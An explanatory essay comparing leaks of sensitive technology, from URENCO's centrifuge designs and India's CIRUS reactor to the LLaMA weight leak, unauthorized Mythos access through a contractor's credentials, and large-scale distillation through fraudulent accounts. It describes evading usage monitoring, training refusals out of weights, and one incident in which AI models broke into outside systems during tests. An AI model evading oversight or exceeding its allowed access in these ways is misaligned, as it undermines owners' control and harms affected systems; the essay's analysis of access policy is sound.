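Others besides Khan also passed on URENCO's designs. In the late 1980s, Iraq recruited Bruno Stemmler, Walter Busse and Karl-Heinz Schaab, German specialists who had worked on centrifuges at MAN, a Munich company that did development work for URENCO's German side. They sold Iraq advice and classified drawings, and Schaab also supplied carbon-fiber rotors. By 1990, Iraq had a few test centrifuges running but was far from having an enrichment plant. A German court convicted Schaab of treason in 1999.

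In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq could get a nuclear weapons capability by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier soon sold it a substantial reactor, as Miller (2017) recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Iraq instead worked on enriching uranium, using electromagnets more than centrifuges, which need no reactor and are easy to hide. Miller thinks Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War of 1991 ended the program.

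### Countries, subcontractors or vetting?

Stricter vetting might not have kept Khan out. As far as anyone knows, he had no contact with Pakistani intelligence in 1972, and he offered his services only after India's test. A background check can't detect a plan the applicant hasn't made yet. A rule against hiring citizens of nonmember countries would have stopped him, but not the three Germans, who were citizens of a member state and seem to have acted mainly for money.

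Both leaks came through contractors. As early as June 1979, British politicians asked what control URENCO had over work it gave to outside laboratories, according to Hansard. Each contractor was another place where someone had to enforce the rules, and FDO enforced them badly. But contractors did much of the development work, so we would expect some leaks to come from them even if their employees were as reliable as URENCO's own. Nobody has published how many people at each firm had access, so we can't calculate a leak rate.

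Pooling work among three countries seems to have made Khan's theft considerably more valuable. He could have stolen the CNOR and SNOR designs from a purely Dutch program, since both were Dutch and the Netherlands had been working on centrifuges before it joined Britain and Germany. But the G-2, for which Pakistan later abandoned CNOR, was a German design. Its documents were in Almelo, and needed translating, because the three countries had pooled their work. Pooling also meant that the Netherlands could lose German secrets without telling Britain for years. An earlier warning might have led Britain to watch exports to Pakistan more closely.

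Most of the damage, though, came from failure to enforce existing limits. Khan's clearance should have kept him out of Almelo, and Veerman's report should have led to an investigation while Khan was still in Amsterdam. A one-country program with equally lax enforcement would probably have lost its designs too.

URENCO's owners later let more countries use their centrifuges without handing over the designs. Plants in the United States and France received the machines on "black box" terms, under which the host country can run them but does not learn how to make them.

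### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

Pakistan obtained designs that the URENCO partners never meant it to have, whereas India made its first bomb with a reactor that Canada had openly given it.

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that nuclear states help others use atomic energy for civilian purposes. The United States and its allies then began exporting research reactors and training foreign scientists. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water that slows the neutrons inside it. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up near Bombay in 1960.

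All reactors that run on uranium produce some plutonium, but heavy-water reactors are particularly good at producing the kind that suits weapons. India promised to use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave Canada no right to check how India used the reactor. India built its own reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel and used that plutonium in the device it exploded in May 1974. Indian officials called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking their promise. Canada disagreed and cut off nuclear cooperation.

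India was authorized to have the reactor but used it for the wrong purpose. Nothing leaked to anyone without authorized access, so keeping the reactor's design secret or vetting the Canadian engineers better would have made no difference. To prevent the misuse, Canada would have needed inspections, a right to take back the spent fuel, or a different customer.

Suppliers tightened their terms afterwards. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common export rules. In 1978 the United States began requiring customers to accept safeguards, meaning outside inspections and accounting, at all their nuclear facilities, even those it had not supplied. The group adopted the same condition in 1992.

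### Three attempts to measure the effect

Most countries that received nuclear technology never built a bomb, so we can't estimate how often sharing leads to weapons from famous cases alone. Three political scientists have tried to estimate it using data on many countries over several decades.

Kroenig studied the most dangerous kind of help, which he calls *sensitive nuclear assistance*. This means help with designing or building a bomb, large quantities of weapons-grade material, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. He found 12 recipients between 1945 and 2000. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such assistance.

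He then used a Cox hazard model, which estimates how each factor multiplies the chance that a country without the bomb acquires it in a given year. With no other factors in the model, countries that received assistance were about 28 times as likely to acquire the bomb as those that didn't (*b* = 3.32, where *b* is the coefficient for assistance and the multiplier is *e^b*). After he accounted for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, they were about eight times as likely (*b* = 2.09). Among the 18 countries with weapons programs, recipients were a little over four times as likely (*b* = 1.48).

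The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The estimate is an eightfold increase in risk, but the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from Kroenig's standard error, runs from about twofold to about 28-fold. Such a wide range is expected with only nine acquisitions. The risk can also remain small even after a large increase. Nine of the 12 recipients had no bomb in 2000, though North Korea tested one in 2006.

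Fuhrmann (2009) looked at sharing much more broadly in *Spreading Temptation*, assembling more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely both to start weapons programs and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. His case studies were India and Pakistan.

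Miller asked more narrowly whether having a nuclear energy program, meaning a power reactor in operation or under construction, leads to weapons. He found 28 countries that had such programs and never pursued the bomb between 1945 and 2009. The energy program came before the weapons program in only five countries, and of those, only Argentina had a power reactor running by the time its weapons program began. Scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

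Miller compared countries with and without nuclear energy programs for each year from 1954 to 2000. Countries with energy programs had a 0.51 percent chance of starting a weapons program in a given year, compared with 0.20 percent for the rest. When he counted only reactors already in operation, the chance was lower for countries with them, at 0.17 percent compared with 0.25 percent. There were just 15 new weapons programs in total. In seven of Miller's nine regression models, energy programs were associated with a slightly lower chance of pursuing weapons. One of the other two, which controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, put the odds 40 percent higher for countries with energy programs. None of the nine effects was statistically significant.

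Miller also compared success rates among countries that pursued the bomb. Four of the nine with a nuclear energy program succeeded, against three of the eight without one. Moving North Korea into the first group changes the rates to 50 percent and about 29 percent, which would look like a substantial advantage. He concedes that his tests have limited statistical power, so they are better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

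### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as sharing:

| Study | What counts as sharing | Counts CIRUS? | Counts Khan's theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | Bomb designs, weapons-grade material, enrichment and reprocessing plants | No | No |
| Fuhrmann | Civilian nuclear cooperation agreements | Yes | No |
| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | No | No |

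Kroenig leaves out research reactors, so India appears in his data as a country that built the bomb without sensitive help. Miller also leaves them out, because many countries with research reactors never go on to nuclear power. He notes that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Quite possibly, enrichment plants are very dangerous, research cooperation is somewhat dangerous and power reactors are not very dangerous, in which case all three authors could be right.

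None of the three studies measures leaks, since they all count what governments shared on purpose. Kroenig counts Pakistan as a recipient from 1974, because of a French deal for a reprocessing plant and later help from China. His data leave out the centrifuge designs that Khan stole, which gave Pakistan its route to highly enriched uranium. His estimate of the effect of authorized assistance may therefore include part of what the theft achieved, although the result held when he removed Pakistan from the data.

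A harder problem is that governments that want the bomb seek help, so when one builds a bomb, it is hard to tell whether the help made it possible or the government was determined enough to succeed without it. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors after starting weapons programs. Miller tries to address this by comparing each year's reactors with the following year's decision about weapons, but governments can plan well over a year ahead. Sweden set up its energy program in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, and then never fully pursued one.

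In a companion study, Fuhrmann also found that suppliers favor allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if the suppliers are democracies, other democracies. A country that shares a supplier's enemy has its own reasons to want a bomb, so we'd expect recipients to seek weapons more often than other countries even if the help had no effect.

Kroenig's best answer is to compare countries that already had weapons programs, because all of them presumably wanted the bomb to some degree. Among these countries, assistance was still associated with about four times the risk of getting the bomb. When he also matched recipients with similar nonrecipients, the estimate rose to more than 13 times. But matching can only balance what the researcher has measured, and nobody has a good measure of how badly a government wants nuclear weapons. In Israel's case, though, it's hard to believe that assistance made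 little difference. France built the country a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists and gave it a weapon design, and Israel had a bomb within about a decade.

### What suppliers could still withhold

Miller suggests that energy programs might not lead to weapons, even though they teach useful skills, because they attract attention and make a country depend on foreign suppliers. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking the bomb. Analysts underestimated progress in about 15 percent of assessments of countries with energy programs and 52 percent of the others. But they overestimated progress far more often for countries with energy programs, so they were right only about a third of the time in both groups. Still, suspicion can be enough to bring pressure. Among countries pursuing weapons, those with energy programs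 were under American nonproliferation sanctions in 29 percent of years, compared with 9 percent for those without.

In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over Taiwan's nuclear program. Most said Taiwan had to accept the demands because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear plants and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programs in the late 1970s, though both also feared losing American military protection.

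These restraints depend on governments being willing to use them. The United States waived sanctions on India and Pakistan when other foreign policy goals seemed more important. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, credits treaties, American security commitments and the threat of penalties with keeping the number of nuclear states low, but sees new reasons to doubt that this record will last.

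The restraints also depend on what the supplier has already handed over. Taiwan needed new deliveries of enriched fuel to keep its reactors running. India's CIRUS reactor ran on natural uranium fuel that India could make itself, so by 1974 Canada could withhold little that would have stopped it.

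## How did the weights of Meta's LLaMA become public?

In early 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave applicants the weights of its language model LLaMA, which left it with even less control over the recipients than Canada had over India. About a week after Meta began taking applications, anyone with an internet connection could download the model.

### From application form to torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023. The model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. It was strong for its size at the time. Meta said the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on many tests. Meta argued in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that few researchers had full access to large language models, which slowed work on problems such as bias and misinformation.

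Meta promised to decide on access case by case. Academics and people in government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply. The license allowed only noncommercial use. Applicants filled in an online form, and Meta sent a personal download link to those it approved.

On Friday, March 3, a torrent of the model appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so no single website has to host it. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* names the poster as "llamanon" and dates the post to Thursday, a day earlier than other accounts. Someone then filed a request on Meta's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently",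 asking the company to add the torrent link. The request also included the link to Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about having to apply.

Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

### Who leaked it, and how many people could have?

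Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The torrent included a download script containing the private link that Meta had sent to one recipient, which is a good clue to the leaker's identity. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, noticed that the link still worked and published it.

The files therefore almost certainly came out through Meta's access program rather than a break-in. An approved researcher may have posted them, but a colleague could have borrowed the link, or an applicant could have lied on the form. Meta said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and refused to answer questions from The Verge about the leak's origin. It could presumably have matched the link to a name, but it doesn't seem to have announced one.

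Even though the leaker has not been named, the effect of widening access is clearer with LLaMA than at Los Alamos, where most of the known spies would have had access even if fewer people had been admitted. If Meta had kept LLaMA to its own staff, no outsider would have had a download link to misuse.

It is much less clear how many people had access. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023). But that figure doesn't show how many requests were approved, and many may have come after the leak made the model famous. There seems to be no published figure for approvals, either in total or by March 3, so we can't calculate a per-person leak rate. One leak among 500 people would imply a rate 200 times as high as one leak among 100,000.

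### Meta's response and the senators' letter

Meta did not deny the leak. On March 6 it said it would keep releasing its AI tools to approved researchers, according to Reuters' *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* (Nellis, 2023). It also tried to remove copies. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes a takedown notice that Meta sent about one GitHub user's LLaMA repository, which then went offline.

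Some onlookers suspected that Meta didn't mind the leak. One commenter on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* pointed out that the request containing the torrent link had been on Meta's own page for days, and wondered whether the leak was a publicity stunt. The takedown notices count against this theory, and neglect would explain just as well why the request stayed up.

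In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they called the protections "seemingly minimal" and said Meta should have known that the model would spread. They complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a message in which a swindler poses as someone's son in need of money. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an interface instead of the files. They also acknowledged that having the full model allows research that closed systems don't, and that open models can keep a few firms from dominating the field.

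The senators had a strong case that Meta should have seen the leak coming. Six months earlier, the weights of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, had leaked after a similar release that gave researchers access first. But Meta said it had shared its previous language models in the same way, and Vice called LLaMA the first proprietary model from a major technology firm to leak to the public. If both statements are right, the same procedure had worked before, perhaps because fewer people wanted the earlier models.

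### Why Meta could not get the files back

Meta had very little time to react. Presser's script downloaded all four versions, 219 gigabytes in total, in 98 minutes. Meta shut off the private link a couple of hours after he published it, but by then he had copied everything to another storage service, and he pointed the script there. The torrent was also still running, and anyone who finished downloading could share the files with others.

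Meta could keep LLaMA private only if every recipient protected the files. One leak was enough to supply everyone else, however careful the other recipients were. To recall the model, Meta would have had to find every copy, including those on offline drives. The owner also cannot repair the copies itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the host of a closed model can send a fix to every user, whereas people who hold their own copies may never install it.

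The license could deter only people whom Meta could identify and who had something to lose, so someone posting anonymously on 4chan had little reason to worry about it. Presser expected Meta to leave individual users alone, since suing them would hurt its reputation among researchers, but he warned that anyone who started charging for access to LLaMA would hear from Meta's lawyers. The license therefore probably restrained companies more than hobbyists. The personal download link might also have deterred a leaker who remembered that it could be traced, but the person who leaked LLaMA either forgot this or didn't care.

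Other developers were weighing the same risk. *BloombergGPT*, a March 2023 paper on a language model for finance, warns that limiting access to selected researchers does not guarantee that a model won't leak. The developers kept their model's weights private, mainly because people can extract pieces of training text from a model's weights, and theirs was trained on a private collection of financial documents.

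### What people built with it

LLaMA could continue a piece of text but had no special training in answering questions. At first, even the smallest version needed close to 30 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card, more than most home computers had. Hobbyists reduced this requirement within days, largely through *quantization*, which stores each of the model's numbers less precisely. They soon had LLaMA running on a single consumer graphics card, and one programmer ran the smallest version on an ordinary desktop processor at several words a second, according to Analytics India Magazine. Another user reported running the largest version on one rented data-center chip for $1.50 an hour.

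By early April, volunteers were improving llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. A post on justine's web page (2023) announced a version that loaded the model faster and advised new users to request the weights from Meta. This meant people could build on LLaMA without endorsing the leak, although nobody could check where a user's copy had come from.

Others turned LLaMA into chatbots by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a small set of examples. Researchers at Stanford made one called Alpaca by distillation, training LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model, and got similar abilities at modest cost. They took it down shortly after its release because it gave false and troubling answers. By April 19, Willison (2023) was trying out LLaVA, which could discuss pictures and was built on Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA.

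Some of this could have happened without the leak, because university researchers could apply to Meta for the weights. The leak probably mattered more to hobbyists, whom Meta's program was not designed to serve.

On July 18, Meta released Llama 2 with weights that people could download and use commercially, under a policy that banned uses such as fraud and harassment. Meta received more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, according to its *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that the company had been fighting to take down the first model's weights a few months earlier.

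Meta might well have released Llama 2 openly even if the first model had never leaked. Meta may have learned from the leak how much outsiders would do for free, but its researchers already shared most of their work, and the company had commercial reasons to go further. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, argues that a large firm with many products can gain more from other people's improvements to a model than it would earn by selling access.

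Leaks mattered much less once Meta planned to publish its weights. The largest version of Llama 3.1 also reportedly leaked before its release, according to *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but Meta was about to publish the weights anyway. In August 2026, Meta again announced a focus on open-weight models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

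### Stable Diffusion and miqu

Stability AI and its partners developed Stable Diffusion, the image generator that leaked before LLaMA. In August 2022, more than 10,000 testers were using it to make 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The company also let researchers apply for the weights and promised a public release soon. By mid-August, just over a thousand researchers had received access, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

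The weights then appeared on 4chan. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* gives the date as August 17, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) puts the leak 12 days after testers first got access to the model on the company's computers. It is not publicly known who posted the weights or whether they came from one of the thousand researchers.

Stability AI released the model to the public on August 22 (Willison, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, 2022), so the leak gave people the weights about five days early. Users on 4chan used the leaked weights to make fake pornographic images of celebrities, and similar images spread on Reddit, which banned several forums for sharing them (OECD, *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation*, 2022). This seriously harmed real people, but anyone could have made the same images with the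 official release, so the leak was responsible for only a few days of the harm.

The third case involved paying customers. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users found that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one test. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, soon said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. It was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers.

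Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from. If Mistral gave each customer a different watermark, that would explain how it traced the leak, though Mensch did not say so in his statement.

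Miqu is the only one of the three leaks whose source the developer has publicly described. It also leaked from what sounds like the smallest group, a few customers. But the number of customers understates the number of people with access, because each customer has employees, and Mistral may not have known how many of them could copy the file.

There seems to be no confirmed leak of a company's model weights in 2025 or 2026. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but they are not known to have copied its weights.

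### Did the LLaMA leak do more harm or good?

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted that "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" would soon follow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more generally that nobody knew everything models like LLaMA could do, so the more of them were in circulation, the more likely someone was to discover a dangerous ability in one. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in the worst position, because the public still had little access while anyone with bad intentions could get the model.

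There is little evidence that the leak caused harm. Three months later, the senators' examples of how people had used LLaMA were automated Tinder profiles and conversations, and Alpaca's bad answers. They also noted that criminals were misusing ChatGPT for phishing and malware, which suggests that bad actors didn't need LLaMA. The Verge quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan as saying there seemed to be no documented cases of the predicted wave of malicious use. But that was within a week of the leak, and people usually can't tell from a spam message which model wrote it, so the lack of cases is only partly reassuring.

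Further evidence of benefits is mostly about open models in general. *Position* (2025), a paper that favors requiring AI companies to release small models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA derivatives to work on safety problems, such as defending models against attempts to bypass their safeguards. It also reports 7.7 million downloads of the most popular variant. These figures cover the whole LLaMA family up to 2025, including versions that Meta released openly, so they are weak evidence of what the leak contributed.

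Habibi compared the GitHub activity of about 6,400 people who had contributed code for papers on language models with that of about 4,800 contributors to popular software unrelated to AI. After LLaMA's release, the language-model researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 percent relative to the other group, depending on the method and the period.

The result is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether the leak helped. Habibi's main estimates leave out the first seven days after Meta's announcement, and the torrent appeared just as that period ended. Nearly all the post-release data therefore also comes from after the leak, and the study has no data on who used LLaMA or how they got it. Research on language models was booming anyway, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. When Habibi ended the analysis just before that date, the increase was smaller but still sizable. The measure also treats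 a rise from one contribution a week to two the same as a rise from 20 to 40, so the percentages may exaggerate how much extra work people did. Habibi warns against strong causal claims.

Some of the harm was to research sharing. Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit AI laboratory EleutherAI and supported open models, said the leak would make companies less willing to trust academics. A researcher who passes on a file gets the benefit of openness once, but may make the next company less likely to share anything. Meta didn't react this way, but a company less enthusiastic about openness might have.

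The leak probably did little harm or good beyond what would have happened anyway. Four and a half months later, Meta released Llama 2, which businesses could legally use. But the leak was fairly harmless because LLaMA was not very dangerous, not because anyone contained it. Presser, who had helped spread the files, wrote at the time that sharing models this way might become dangerous within the next ten years.

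## Is access through an interface safer than handing out copies?

After the LLaMA leak, senators wrote to Meta and asked whether it had considered offering an interface instead of the files. Three years later, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview through an interface. Outsiders reportedly began using the model on the day the company announced it, but as far as anyone knows, they never got the weights.

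### What the owner keeps

Participants in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. A platform that runs a model presumably has to hold its weights, so those three companies may have had them too. The other participants sent requests and got text back.

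An owner who keeps the weights can also keep records of what people ask. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that customers of these models must by default let the company store their data for 30 days so it can monitor for misuse. Some security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing can keep it for now. They have good reason to want such an agreement, since a bank that asks a model to find flaws in its software is creating a list of ways to break into the bank. But without records, Anthropic can't go back and check what someone did with a customer's account.

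The owner can also offer different people different versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organizations can use, are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Shevlane doubted that an owner could hold back only the dangerous part of a model's files, but with an interface the owner can at least try, because every request passes through its filters. On one test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, so the filters seem to hinder honest scientists little. People find ways around such filters, but someone who has the weights can often train the refusals out of the model.

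Finally, the owner can withdraw access. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the versions then current. Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers. It began restoring Mythos 5 to some US organizations two weeks later, and the government lifted the restrictions on both models at the end of the month. Meta could not have withdrawn LLaMA this way, even under a government order. The shutdown also cut off people using the model to repair software.

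### How outsiders got to use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. About 50 organizations had access, since Anthropic listed 11 outside launch partners and "over 40 additional organizations". News reports often give the total as 40.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private channel on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The channel's members look for information about unreleased AI models. They got access without sophisticated hacking. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Details from an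 earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, helped them work out where to find the model.

The leak gave the group use of the model but no copy that it could post as a torrent. The group's access depended on a connection that Anthropic or the vendor could close.

### What Anthropic confirmed and what the group claimed

Bloomberg's anonymous source backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use Mythos in April, but much weaker evidence of what the group had been doing with it. The source said the members used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) repeats the claim that they were "building simple websites". The source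 also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. People who have broken into something have an obvious reason to describe their activities as harmless, and people in a forum about secret models have some reason to exaggerate what they can access.

According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its vendors' environments, and that it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. VKTR, a technology news site, pointed out that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. The company doesn't seem to have published any findings since, so the contractor's role, the start date and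 the claim that the use was harmless still rest on Bloomberg's reporting.

Anthropic may know much more, since it could presumably look up what the group asked. Meta had no such records for people who downloaded LLaMA from a torrent.

However, nobody seems to have noticed the leak from the records. Anthropic spoke of investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the leak from journalists, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on April 23 that the group reportedly still had access. Requests sent with a contractor's credentials probably looked like the contractor's work. Monitoring may still have had some effect, because SiliconANGLE reports that the group avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. People running a copy on their own computers would have had no such reason to avoid those tasks.

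### Would a smaller program have prevented it?

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He said that thousands of people across the invited companies probably had access, and that each addition to the group made a leak more likely.

He may well be right about the risk, but this leak is poor evidence for it. The forum member worked for an evaluation contractor, not for one of the roughly 50 invited organizations. Anthropic would have needed testers even if it had invited only five organizations, or none. As with Khan, who worked for a subcontractor, the weak point was a supplier. It isn't clear whether this contractor had permission to use Mythos or only Anthropic's other models. If it was only the others, someone had also failed to enforce an existing limit.

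The publicity around the launch may have contributed more than the number of participants did. Tim Mackey of Black Duck, a software security firm, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had been "effectively a challenge" to outsiders. Meanwhile, the short list of participants left out CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, though the National Security Agency was already using the model.

Some commentators drew larger conclusions. Lindner thought that if a random forum had got in, China already had too. Daring Fireball asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies didn't have access. The question is fair, because an intelligence service could recruit a contractor's employee and wouldn't demonstrate its access to a reporter. But nobody has produced evidence that any of them had access. Daring Fireball also argued that either Mythos was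 dangerous and the leak was a colossal failure, or the leak didn't matter and Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. A dangerous tool may reach people who only want to build websites, so the group's behavior can't settle which is true.

### From 50 organizations to the public

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They are in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. In the spring, the White House had objected to adding about 70. Anthropic said it had since worked closely with the government, and that each new organization would have to meet its security requirements before getting access.

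Anthropic argued that it had limited time because it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release, and knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards on the risky areas. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2 itself.

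There seem to have been no public reports of another group of outsiders getting into a Mythos model since April. That is only mildly reassuring, because the April leak became known when someone chose to tell a reporter.

In a later incident, which Anthropic disclosed over the summer, its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incident as "a failure of operational security" as well as bad behavior by the models. No outsider gained access to a model, but a supplier had again made the mistake.

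The other incident bears more directly on interfaces. In October, researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including internal messages. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached source code or model weights, and that it shut off the access the day they reported it. An interface protects the weights only as well as the owner protects its own computers. Anyone who stole the weights from those computers would have a copy, however carefully the owner had vetted its customers.

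### Learning from the answers

Customers can also extract some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights or using someone else's login. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, discards the poor answers, and trains its own model to imitate the rest. Stanford researchers did this on a small scale to build Alpaca.

Distillation is slower than copying a file and transfers less. The developer needs a reasonably good model to start with and the computers to train it, and the new model improves mainly at the kinds of task the questions cover. A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the model assigned to words that didn't appear in the answer. An interface usually returns only the answer itself, so outsiders learn less from each one.

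People who can reach a model only through an interface can partly make up for that limit by asking a large number of questions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a per-account limit would have to be strict to stop a campaign like this.

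The price wouldn't stop one either. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $2 million, plus a smaller sum for the questions. Most developers of large models could afford that.

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Distillation is indeed common, since developers regularly distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and it is not in itself illegal. The American complaint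 is about who does it and how. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, and the accounts Anthropic described were fraudulent.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

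The published figures can't settle how much copying helped, because they count questions rather than improvements in the models trained on the answers. DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three companies Anthropic accused, accounted for about 1 percent of the exchanges, which counts against the idea that the amount of copying explines which companies do well. But Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, and a few well-chosen questions may improve a model more than millions of ordinary ones. It seems more likely that copying helped modestly, since a company that distills still has to do much of its own engineering, and methods also spread through publication and independent discovery. To test this properly, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results.

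Distillation also depends on access widening to the public, whereas the White House objected to widening it among vetted organizations. A false customer would have trouble hiding among 50 or even 200 vetted organizations, but thousands of accounts are much easier to hide among the customers of a product on public sale. Anthropic's Fable models therefore pass requests that look like distillation to a weaker model, though an honest customer with similar questions may get worse answers.

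### Copies and interfaces compared

An interface is clearly safer when the main worry is that a technology will spread permanently. It offers much less protection if an outsider could do serious harm in a few days of use.

| | Leaked weights | Borrowed use of an interface | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Hours to copy | Immediate | Usually weeks or months, including training |
| **Can the owner reverse it?** | No | It can end access, but the user keeps the answers | It can close accounts, but the new model remains |
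| **Can the owner detect it?** | Perhaps the theft, but not later use | Yes, if it checks its records | Often, from patterns across accounts |
| **What does the outsider get?** | The whole model | Whatever the user obtains while connected | Part of the model's ability |

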